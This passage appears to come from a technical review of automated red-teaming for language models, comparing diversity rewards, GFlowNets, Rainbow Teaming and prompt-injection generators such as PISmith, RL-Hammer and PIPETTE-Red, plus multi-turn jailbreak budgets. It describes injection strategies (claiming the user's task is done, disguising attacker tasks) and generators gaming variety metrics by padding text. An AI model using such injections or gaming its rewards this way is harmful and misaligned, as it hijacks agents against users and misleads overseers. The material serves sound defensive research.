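Against a small target based on GPT-2, thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave failure rates of 86.9%, 68.6% and 48.5%, so the developer can choose in advance how many failures to give up for variety. At the highest threshold, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 for variety of wording (higher is better) and had an average embedding distance of 0.38. Hong and colleagues' method scored 0.57 and 0.36 at the same failure rate, and training on success alone scored 0.04 and 0.03.

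Most of that variety came with little loss in failure rate. Training for success alone gave a failure rate of 88.5%, less than two points higher than either alternative. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the failure rate by 38 points and raised embedding distance only from 0.38 to 0.40.

Zhao and colleagues also added the nearest-neighbour reward, but not the constraint, to Hong and colleagues' method. At a failure rate near 48%, the average distance was 0.387, compared with 0.355 for the original method and 0.402 for DiveR-CT. The nearest-neighbour reward may therefore account for most of the gain, although three runs of the original method varied by about 0.04. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the nearest-neighbour reward in DiveR-CT with the average over the whole record. This trained the generator on average distance, which reached 0.411, the highest of all, but the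 wording was less varied.

The constraint matters more with a difficult target. Fixed weights that balance success and novelty on one target may let novelty dominate on another. With its usual weights, Hong and colleagues' method had a substantially lower failure rate against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. DiveR-CT adjusted λ during training and maintained both its failure rate and the variety of its test cases.

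### Varied goals first

With novelty rewards, the generator has to discover what to vary. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, have another language model do part of this by writing thousands of goals or extracting them from an existing collection of attacks. The goals are easy to vary because they don't have to work as attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to achieve whichever goal it receives. Each goal comes with a criterion that a judge model uses to check the target's response. If the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise, the judge checks whether the response does so.

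A generator could still use one trick for every goal, so it makes several attempts at each, five in training and ten in testing. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt onwards, its reward is

success × novelty × brevity

Because these terms are multiplied, a successful attempt that copies an earlier one earns almost no reward, whereas averaging would let it keep much of its reward. The brevity term was added because the generator had learned to make its attempts look different by padding them with arbitrary text. On the first attempt, closeness to a plain example of the goal replaces novelty, so the variety of first attempts depends on the variety of the examples.

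The novelty term is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, and is meant to measure style. Beutel and colleagues first find the directions in which the goals' embeddings vary, then remove those directions from each attempt's embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for subject and the second for style. Two satirical articles on different subjects might have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), with a cosine distance of 1.28. With the subject removed, both become (0, 0.6) and the distance is zero, so the generator gets no novelty reward for changing only the subject.

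They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, with a classifier of unsafe content as the final oracle. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Generator | Failure rate | Embedding distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
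| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method found failures at a rate 17 points lower than rewarding success alone, but its cases were far more varied, though still less varied than the untrained generator's. Results also varied widely between runs, by 13 points for the full method and 42 points for the novelty rewards. Beutel and colleagues read the cases produced with the novelty rewards and found them fairly uniform, despite the measured improvement.

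The full method's weakness was that the generator's attacks had little to do with its goals. Judged by each goal's own criterion, the method's success was only 3%, compared with 15% for the version with one attempt. For this task, Beutel and colleagues had averaged the goal's criterion with the general classifier of unsafe content. An attack that drew the wrong kind of unsafe response could therefore still get half of the success score, and the generator learned to produce such attacks. They had multiplied the other terms together so that the generator couldn't neglect any of them, and multiplying these two scores might have helped as well.

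The problem did not arise with prompt injections, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. The full method achieved 35% of its goals there, versus 2% for the untrained generator. Its style distance was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the version with one attempt, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each case with a probability proportional to its reward:

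*p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*

*Z* is the total reward of all possible cases. In the three-mode example, it is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6, so A and C each get 0.9/2.6, or 35% of the output, and B gets 31%. The average success is (0.9² + 0.8² + 0.9²)/2.6 = 0.87. The KL-penalised generator at β = 0.1 has a slightly higher average success, 0.88, but it gives only 15% of its output to B and 4% to C.

The split is even only because each mode has one case. Suppose A has 1,000 wordings, B has 100 and C has 10, with the same success rates as before. The rewards then add up to 900 for A, 80 for B and 9 for C, so A makes up 91% of the output and C makes up 1%. The rule generates equally successful cases equally often, so a failure mode with many wordings still dominates.

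Harmless cases cause another difficulty, because a real classifier rarely scores them at exactly zero. If a million harmless cases each scored 0.001, they would contribute 1,000 to *Z* and take up over 99% of the output. Lee and colleagues, who applied GFlowNets to this problem, therefore use a sharpened reward:

*R*(*x*) = *s*^(1/β) × *p*₀(*x*)^(1/γ)

Here *s* is the classifier's confidence that the target's response is toxic, and *p*₀ is the starting model, which keeps the text natural. Setting β to 0.1 raises the scores to the tenth power. If the classifier scored A and C at 0.9 and B at 0.8, then without the *p*₀ factor B's share would fall to 13%. At β = 0.02 it would be 0.1%. A small enough β therefore removes B, as the penalised objective did.

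The naturalness factor also means that training again favors cases the starting model was already likely to generate. With γ at 1, this reward leads to the same optimum as a KL penalty with log *s* as the reward, so C would again be 20 times rarer than A. A GFlowNet trained on this reward can therefore have the same optimum as ordinary reinforcement learning, in which case any advantage has to come from how training reaches it.

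It learns by minimising

(log *Z* + log *p*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

which is zero when the case has its proper share. The generator doesn't know *Z*, so it learns an estimate alongside its weights. Suppose the estimate is right and A fills 81% of the output. Then *Z* × *p* is 2.6 × 0.81 = 2.1, more than A's reward of 0.9, and the update makes A rarer even though it usually works. The same rule can learn from cases that the current generator didn't write. Lee and colleagues use this to replay old cases and to try out more random ones.

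The two parts of their reward were hard to balance. The GFlowNet produced varied but weak cases with some values of β, and effective but similar ones with others. Against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with safety training, only 12% of the GFlowNet's cases caused a failure. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes had become too rare to learn from.

A second training stage addresses this problem. It collects all the cases from GFlowNet training that pass minimum scores for toxicity and naturalness, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, giving each equal weight so that small differences in success above the minimums no longer matter. This raised the failure rate against Gemma to 85%. Against Llama 2 7B chat, the second stage took two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

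Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success made Gemma fail 98% of the time, but the cases were nearly identical and worked on only one of ten other models. The two-stage generator's cases worked on all ten, with failure rates from 23% to 77%. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (August 2026), Ozcam, Onen and colleagues reported a similar improvement with newer small models. The two stages raised the failure rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between cases from 0.62 to 0.54, though the researchers still considered 0.54 high.

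### Removing the unstable estimate

Errors in the estimate of *Z* can make training unstable. If the estimate were 0.1 in the three-mode example, *Z* × *p* for A would be 0.08, well below its reward, and the update would make A more common although it already fills 81% of the output. Over many fresh samples such errors mostly cancel, but in a small batch they add a lot of noise. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that a GFlowNet they trained to assemble molecules from fragments failed to learn when the parameter for *Z* started at 0, and began to learn only when the parameter started at 10.

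Their method compares cases in pairs:

(log(*p*(*x*₁)/*p*(*x*₂)) − log(*R*(*x*₁)/*R*(*x*₂)))²

Dividing one probability by the other cancels *Z*, so the method doesn't need to estimate it. If A is 20 times as common as C and has the same reward, the update makes A rarer and C more common. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same as before, provided that every case has a positive reward and a positive probability. Comparing all the pairs in a batch takes little computation because the program can reuse each case's probability and score.

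A noisy oracle could make two equally good cases look different, so the method ignores pairs whose rewards are close, including A and C. A and C can still reach the right balance if training compares each with the same weaker case.

Stable-GFlowNet also replaces the naturalness factor with a pass-or-fail check. A case gets no reward if the average probability of its few least likely words under the starting model is too low. The reward for any case that passes depends only on its success.

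Kwon and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against a target of the same size, then took the cases that made the target fail, out of 1,024, and clustered them by similarity of meaning. The original GFlowNet produced about 18 clusters and Stable-GFlowNet 134, with 94% and 93% of cases causing failures. Their tests of separate components suggest that replacing the naturalness factor, which freed the generator from its starting model's preferences, increased variety more than the pairwise loss did. With the original loss, this replacement raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121.

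Neither version rewards a generator for looking for failure modes it has never seen. Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since Lee and colleagues' approach needs an initial set of attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that GFlowNets still settle on a few easily found modes, and gives examples that all fall into one category of harm. Its extension of the method found attacks in 6 of 11 categories.

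### An archive with a place for each kind

In all these methods, different kinds of case compete for one generator's output. An archive removes that competition. It is a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of features, and a new case can replace an old one only in its own cell. Researchers call this approach quality-diversity search. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten categories of risk by ten styles of attack. After filling it with some initial attempts, the program repeats these steps:

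1. Pick a stored case at random.
2. Pick a cell to improve, favouring cells whose present case works badly.
3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the stored case to suit that cell.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original's.
5. Run it on the target.
6. If the cell is empty, store the new case. Otherwise, have a judge model compare the two responses, and keep the case that drew the more harmful one.

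If A, B and C are in different cells, all three remain, and the average success is again 0.87. If A and B share a cell, B is dropped.

After 2,000 rounds, Samvelyan and colleagues had 100 cases for each target. About 92% worked against Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two less protected models. Borrowing from other cells helped the search fill more cells. In a version that looked for trivia questions the target would answer wrongly, the search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the mutator wrote every question from scratch.

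A full grid can still contain very similar cases. Without step 4, the failure rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. Self-BLEU rose because the search reused the same effective wording in many cells, which is possible when categories overlap.

The label on a cell may also be wrong. In the standard algorithm, as described in *RainbowPlus* (2025), the program determines the cell from the finished case. Samvelyan and colleagues instead choose the cell in advance and rely on the mutator to follow instructions, which avoids classifier errors and keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories. One of their two oracles checked that the response matched the assigned risk, but neither checked the style, so a row labelled with ten styles might contain fewer.

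People choose the features before the search begins, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation. A grid that sorts pictures of road signs by sign type and brightness has no cell for snow. A snowy sign might enter the cell for bright stop signs, but a more effective picture with low sun could then replace it. Finer grids reduce this risk, but people still have to think of the extra features.

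Rainbow Teaming is also mostly a search. An ordinary language model, whose weights never change, mutates the cases by following handwritten instructions. The search produces a collection of cases, so testing another target thoroughly means running the search again, although the stored cases worked on other models about half as often, on average, as on the original target. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) combines an archive with trained generators. The archive's grid still comes from existing lists of risks and styles, and language models decide each case's style.

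### What counts as different, and what it costs

The price column below compares each method with a less varied version from the same study. Its entries can't be used to rank the methods, because the targets and oracles differ between studies.

| Method | Cases count as different when | Price in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NAG | The target's outputs differ | 89% to 76% as the weight on variety rises from 0.1 to 10 |
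| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | Their wording or embeddings differ from all earlier cases | 88.5% to 87%, 96% to 69% or 92% to 37%, depending on the study |
| DiveR-CT | Their wording differs, or their embeddings differ from the nearest earlier ones | 88.5% to 87%, 69% or 49%, as the developer chooses |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | Their goals differ, or their embeddings differ with the goal removed | 96% to 79% |
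| GFlowNet with a second stage | Their texts are not identical | 98% to 85% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | Their texts are not identical | None measured, 92% to 93% |
| Rainbow Teaming | They have different cells, and a rewrite differs from its original | 99% to 92% for the similarity check |

The losses from novelty rewards are the least predictable. They were under two points for Zhao and colleagues, 27 for Beutel and colleagues and 55 for Kwon and colleagues. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights may need tuning for each model or task, so a comparison that uses one setting may be unfair to the method.

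Kwon and colleagues tested several of these approaches on one target. Reinforcement learning that rewarded success produced 3 clusters of successful cases, and novelty rewards produced 4. Rainbow Teaming produced 33, with a failure rate of 66%, and Stable-GFlowNet produced 134. The comparison favours methods with many successes, since only successful cases can form clusters. Jailbreak-R1, a larger generator trained on other models, succeeded on only 7% of its cases, but nearly all of its roughly 75 successes were in separate clusters. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes, or about seven per cluster.

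Its lead also shrank on targets it had not trained on. Against Gemma 3 4B, it produced 35 clusters to Rainbow Teaming's 31, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its failure rate was still higher, at 15% compared with 3%.

None of the definitions in the table refers to the cause of a failure. The leap-year questions would receive full credit for embedding distance and could fill every cell of an archive that has one cell per subject. NAG's definition comes closest because it uses the target's response, but one fault can produce many wrong labels.

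## New wording and new failure modes

A set of failures with one cause reveals little about a target's other faults, and retraining on it may do little to fix them. A target retrained on the leap-year questions might learn to handle leap years but still confuse time zones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in AI agents by retraining the same targets on failures found by different generators, then attacking them in ways that were new to those targets.

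The failures came from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in emails, web pages or tool outputs that the agent reads while working for a user. An agent that follows them carries out the attacker's task, such as sending money, and sometimes finishes the user's task too.

### Two generators, one target

The contest was between PISmith and RL-Hammer, two methods that train a language model with GRPO to write injections. PISmith, the method of Yin and colleagues described earlier, rewards spread and gives extra weight to rare successes. RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), trains against an easy target and a defended one together, with partial credit for breaking only one. It drops the KL penalty because even a weight of 0.01 noticeably lowered the generator's rewards. Its injections succeeded in 98% of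 tests on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5.

He and colleagues ran each generator for 250 steps against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 560 task pairs. Each pair combines a user's task with an attacker's task in a simulated environment, and a program checks whether the agent completed either one. PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful cases. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its larger batches gave it about 32,000 attempts, compared with PISmith's 16,000. The gap was smaller against a second target, Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs with 1,783 cases and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% with 1,671.

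The researchers then retrained each target on each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the target earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing the attacker's. In imitation, it learned to repeat, with an injection present, the actions the original model had taken without one.

The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, and three attacks that the retrained targets had not seen. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a model's chat messages. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrite an injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. The table gives the worst-case failure rate, which is the highest rate among the three attacks.

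| Target | Retraining | With RL-Hammer's cases | With PISmith's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker target in three of the four settings. Only the first gap, 19 against 11, is large, and the other three are only one or two task pairs each. Even the first gap is not decisive, because chance alone would produce one at least that wide about one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. Comparing the results pair by pair might be more conclusive, since both targets faced the same 40 pairs.

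The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Zorz points out that the researchers picked these pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

On the same 40 pairs, the original Llama-3.1-8B failed 17.5% of the time under genetic search and 7.5% under TAP. After reinforcement learning, its worst-case failure rate was 25.0% or 27.5%, higher than both. The higher rate may come from ChatInject, or retraining on these cases may have made the target easier for a search to break.

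In June, the same team had seen retraining make a model more vulnerable to one kind of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and RL-Hammer's cases. The model's average failure rate under five unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but under one of the five it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RL-Hammer's cases had clustered on two templates, and the researchers think the model learned to filter out those two templates.

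The contest is therefore good evidence that finding more failures doesn't guarantee a more robust target, but much weaker evidence that it makes the target worse.

### Rewording as a way to earn variety rewards

As an explanation, He and colleagues propose that both generators reuse a few strategies for getting the agent to set the user's instructions aside, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. On this account, PISmith broke more pairs by applying the same few strategies to more tasks.

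Both methods have ways of encouraging variety, but those measure text. PISmith's reward for spread acts on the choice of words. While the average success *r* is below a threshold τ, the reward's weight is

β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − *r*)/τ

and above the threshold it stays at β_base. The pressure to explore is therefore greatest when nothing works and fades once something does. This suits the purpose of Yin and colleagues, who wanted a way into strongly defended targets. It gives the generator little reason to look for a second way in.

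RL-Hammer's basic version has no reward for variety. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues added several such rewards and measured how similar the resulting injections were, with lower numbers meaning more variety.

| Reward for variety | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a judge model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
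| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge model's verdict | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low overlap and low embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Wen and colleagues read the injections and found the same underlying strategy throughout, although these numbers suggested that variety had increased with almost no trade-off. The generator had reduced word overlap by changing capital letters and swapping words, and embedding similarity by putting an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. The judge model's similarity score was no more reliable, since it fell from 0.96 to 0.01 when the generator was only adding irrelevant questions.

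This is the same as the leap-year example, except that training produced it. The evidence comes from reading samples rather than counting strategies, but the tricks are easy to recognise. Wen and colleagues also noticed that training runs with different random seeds produced different strategies. Pooling the output of several runs might therefore give a wider range of strategies than any of the rewards in the table.

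In Beutel and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, ordinary embedding distance also did not reveal a loss of variety. It was 0.23 for the untrained generator and 0.21 for one trained on varied goals with a single attempt at each. Style distance, which ignores differences in subject, fell from 0.78 to 0.56. The attacks became more similar in style, but their varied goals kept the embedding distance nearly unchanged.

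Failure rate can also be misleading. *AutoPI* cites ASPIRE, a red-teaming system whose developers compared two kinds of search. Search that only refined successful attacks reached a failure rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while search that only explored reached 40.0% and found 81. *AutoPI* also cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique. The general attacker had evidently not used that technique as effectively as it could have.

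### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's generator, PIPETTE-Red, earns a reward for strategies that it hasn't used before. The program works as follows:

1. When a case succeeds, a small language model writes one or more records of how it worked. Each record has a short name, the relevant passage and an explanation that leaves out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The program then learns a dictionary of 32 vectors, chosen so that adding up a few of them, with suitable weights, comes close to any explanation in the collection.
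3. For each dictionary vector, the program finds the records that best reconstruct it, and the language model writes a name and description from them. The program merges entries whose descriptions are nearly the same.
4. For a new case, the program finds the mixture of dictionary entries closest to its explanation. A larger language model, the grader, reads the descriptions of the top five entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the case. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the explainability score.
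5. The case earns a coverage reward of

success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 or 0.

Step 2 is called sparse dictionary learning. It minimises

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

The columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries, and Γ holds the weights. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the weights, so most of them end up at zero.

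The method uses mixtures because an injection can combine strategies. Suppose one dictionary entry, (1, 0), represents claiming that the user's task is finished, and another, (0, 1), represents disguising the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. An injection that does both might have the explanation (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine distance is 0.2 from the first entry and 0.4 from the second, so a reward for distance from the nearest earlier case would treat it as partly new. The dictionary reconstructs it exactly, as 0.8 of the first entry plus 0.6 of the second, so if the grader agrees, the injection earns no coverage reward.

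Multiplying by success keeps the generator from earning the reward with nonsense that no strategy explains. The reward also provides a training signal when every case in a group succeeds, whereas plain GRPO provides none because the cases are tied. Suppose five of six successful cases use a known strategy (a score of 1) and one uses a mostly new strategy (a score of 0.25). The coverage rewards are 0 for the five and 0.75 for the new case, which gives advantages of −0.45 and 2.24. PIPETTE-Red normalises each reward separately and gives coverage half the weight of success, so before a final rescaling, coverage adds 1.12 to the new case's advantage and −0.22 to each of the others.

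The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. Otherwise, the generator could find one successful strategy missing from the dictionary and repeat it for full reward until training ended. The program builds each new dictionary from the records kept from earlier rounds, plus new records from cases that scored below 0.5. If it used only the latest cases, old strategies would drop out and the generator could cycle back to them. Without the 0.5 cut-off, thousands of copies of one strategy would dominate the reconstruction error, and rare strategies would hardly affect the dictionary.

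### Coverage curves and hardened agents

To test their explanation of the contest, He and colleagues also built dictionaries from the collections of RL-Hammer and PISmith. For each collection, they learned a dictionary from everything found up to each 25-step mark and scored how well it explained unseen ChatInject attacks. The score should keep rising if a generator keeps finding strategies that such attacks use.

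RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and near 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two marks. PIPETTE-Red's score eventually reached about 0.60 with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B.

The curves fit the explanation, but PISmith's curve drifts downward, which shows a weakness in the measure. A collection can't lose strategies as it grows, so its true coverage can't fall. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the reconstruction. If so, PISmith's dictionary may have left out rare strategies that are in its collection, and the curve would understate its coverage. The curves also concern a single family of attacks, so 0.60 doesn't mean that PIPETTE-Red found 60% of the target's failure modes.

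Retraining on PIPETTE-Red's cases gave the lowest worst-case failure rate in all four settings. The rate was 20.0% for Qwen3-4B and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5.0%, respectively, with imitation.

The comparison with PISmith on Qwen3-4B is especially informative because the two collections were similar in size. PIPETTE-Red broke 395 task pairs and PISmith 385, and PIPETTE-Red had 8,299 cases, only 16% more than PISmith. Yet after reinforcement learning, the worst-case failure rate was 20.0% with PIPETTE-Red's cases and 47.5% with PISmith's. After imitation, the rates were 2.5% and 12.5%. The small difference in size is unlikely to explain these gaps, so the content of the cases, or the way PIPETTE-Red sampled them, probably mattered more.

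An agent can also avoid injections by doing very little. He et al. therefore gave the agents 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. The original Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.21% of them. After imitation on RL-Hammer's cases, it finished 15.46%, so some of its resistance to injection may have come from inactivity. After imitation on PIPETTE-Red's cases, it finished 29.90%, still a considerable loss.

The complete PIPETTE system replaces both retraining methods with its own. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether the material it has just read contains an instruction, and whether the action serves the user's request. During training, a second reward scores each token of the agent's output, favouring tokens that would be more probable if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of the ordinary tasks,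 up from 61.86% originally, and Llama-3.1-8B finished 41.24%. Those gains are only three tasks and one task, so the safe conclusion is that the agents did not become less useful.

They also became much harder to hijack. The table gives failure rates under genetic search, the stronger of the two searches, on the same 40 pairs.

| Target | Original model | Another trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
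| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, already had some training against injections before PIPETTE. Under fixed attacks, the average failure rate was below 0.5% for both small models. But under genetic search, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task on only 90% of the pairs, down from 97.5%. Since these agents were trained with both the more varied cases and the new retraining method, the table doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

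### Other explanations for the gap

Luck may account for part of PISmith's poor showing. If a narrow generator settles on a few strategies in each run, and which ones depends on the seed, RL-Hammer may have happened to find strategies closer to the three test attacks. The comparison would then reflect which strategies each generator found, not how many. Only repeated runs with different seeds could rule this out.

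RL-Hammer's cases may also have made the target less active, giving it fewer chances to do the wrong thing. After reinforcement learning on them, Qwen3-4B finished 54.64% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 60.82% after training on PISmith's cases. Lower activity could explain some of the 20-point gap in failure rate, but probably not most of it, because the target retrained on PIPETTE-Red's cases finished 59.79% of the tasks and still failed only 20.0% of the time.

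PIPETTE-Red's advantage may not come from its coverage reward, because its training also differed from PISmith's in other ways. It trained on twelve task pairs per step with six attempts at each, while PISmith trained on four pairs with sixteen attempts at each. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red made 3,000 visits to task pairs and PISmith made 1,000, which could by itself make PIPETTE-Red's cases more varied. PIPETTE-Red also had a warm-up on several simple fixed attacks, so it may have started with a wider repertoire.

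The coverage reward depends heavily on language models' labels. A model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the strategy records, one with 14 billion grades them, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the grader against human labels. The texts to be labelled are prompt injections, written to make a language model do something other than its assigned task. The smaller model's prompt tells it never to follow instructions inside them, but target models receive similar warnings and sometimes follow the injected instructions anyway.

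The grading rule can give the full coverage reward to a case that is two thirds familiar. The grader lists a case's components, counts critical ones double, and calculates the share that the dictionary covers. It takes a point off the rating if the dictionary lacks any critical component. Suppose a case has three critical components and the dictionary covers two. The share is 4/6, or 67%, which earns a rating of 2, and the missing component lowers it to 1. The explainability score is then 0, so the case gets the full coverage reward. If the grader mistook an irrelevant opening question for a critical component, PIPETTE-Red would reward the same trick that Wen and colleagues found.

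AgentDojo's own checking programs decided whether each attack had succeeded, so the measured robustness doesn't depend on these labels. But the claim that wider coverage of strategies caused the difference in robustness does depend on them.

The June study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing that claim directly. They ran RL-Hammer with and without an earlier version of the dictionary reward, divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, trained a fresh copy of the target on each phase's cases, and tested it with ChatInject. From the first phase to the last, the failure rate rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without the reward and fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with it. The trend favours the reward, but the final difference is only five points, and the first phase differed by 30 points in the other direction. The comparison can't show much, because there was only one run of each kind and runs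 can differ that much so early.

Jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, provide better evidence. *AutoPI* cites a study in which training sets of the same size gave more robustness to unseen attacks when they covered more skills. An equivalent experiment on prompt injection would start from one generator and train it with and without the coverage reward, over several seeds, keeping the warm-up, batch sizes and number of attempts the same. The researchers would then draw training sets from the results, varying the number of strategies and the number of cases independently while keeping the same task pairs. People could label the strategies, or the researchers could use a taxonomy fixed in advance, such as the list of 34 techniques behind *AutoPI*, so that the labels wouldn't come from the dictionary being evaluated. If He and colleagues are right, adding strategies at a fixed size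 should make the target more robust, and adding cases without new strategies should help much less.

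## Making cases more complex

Some failures happen only when several conditions coincide, and a generator that varies one thing at a time won't find them. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as more conditions are combined. The taxonomy behind *AutoPI* contains 132 detailed techniques for prompt injection, which make 8,646 pairs, 374,660 triples and more than six billion sets of six. A tester limited to 10,000 queries could try every pair once, but fewer than 3% of the triples.

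### Size, conditions and difficulty

People use "complex" for three properties of a test case. The first is size, such as the length of a document or the number of turns in a conversation. The second is the number of conditions that must all hold for the target to fail. The third is difficulty, meaning how likely the target is to fail.

The size of a test case is a poor guide to its difficulty. The target from earlier that answers questions about dates might be asked, "How many days are there from 28 February to 1 March 1900?" This question has only twelve words. The answer is one, because 1900 was not a leap year, but a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will answer two. A page-long story about a loan, with five named people and three interest rates, might end by asking how many days there are from 3 May to 10 May, and the target will probably get that right.

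The model fails the short question because the dates fall on either side of the end of February and the year is a century year without a leap day. Both conditions are necessary, since the model's faulty rule would give the right answer if 1900 were changed to 1904 and would not matter if the dates were moved to May.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shows two mazes that both contain a key and a locked door. In one, the agent can walk straight to the goal, so the key is useless and the door acts only as a wall. In the other, the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. Mazes that require the key make up a very small fraction of randomly generated mazes and are potentially the hardest to learn.

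Suppose each condition turns up by chance in one case in ten, independently of the others. Three conditions coincide in one case in 1,000, so 10,000 random cases would include about ten examples. Five conditions coincide in one case in 100,000, and there is a 90% chance that 10,000 random cases would include none.

### What 10,000 queries buy

Count one query as one message to the target and its response. A budget of 10,000 queries can then buy any of the following:

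| Purchase | Most failing cases it can give | When it is the better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 one-step cases | 10,000 | The target fails fairly often, or testers don't yet know where it fails |
| 2,000 five-turn conversations | 2,000 | The failure depends on earlier turns |
| 200 cases refined over 50 queries each | 200 | Failures are rare, and the oracle shows which drafts came closer |

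If the target fails on more than 20% of one-step cases, those cases will produce more than 2,000 failures, which is more than conversations can produce. Refined cases can't produce as many failures as one-step cases once the one-step failure rate passes 2%. At a rate of 0.1%, one-step cases produce only about ten failures, and refinement produces more if it succeeds on more than 5% of its cases. Fifty unrelated attempts at each case would already succeed on 4.9% of cases, so refinement is worthwhile only if the generator learns something from its failed drafts.

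*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn attacks on language models, compared with 35% for single messages. At those rates, a budget of 10,000 messages would produce 3,500 failures if each message were sent on its own, or 1,720 if they were grouped into five-turn conversations. Five independent messages, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal aren't independent, since some goals are harder than others, but part of the advantage of conversations may come from giving the attacker five chances.

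Conversations are worth the extra queries when the target fails only because of earlier messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages and conversations with the same harmful aims. Messages that seemed harmless on their own made the target fail when they were part of a conversation. Conversations also raised the failure rate in the categories of harm where single messages had worked least.

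Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much long attacks depend on their budgets. They ran five conversational attack methods with up to 50 messages per goal and again with at most ten. On GPT-5, the success rate of XTeaming, which can restart with a new strategy, fell from 56.6% to 31.8% with the smaller budget, while that of Crescendo, which keeps to one strategy, hardly changed (24.1% and 24.8%). If every XTeaming attack used its full budget, 10,000 messages would be enough to try 200 goals with the larger budget and succeed on 113, or to try 1,000 goals with the smaller one and succeed on 318. The larger budget makes sense when a tester needs to know whether the target can resist attacks on one particular goal.

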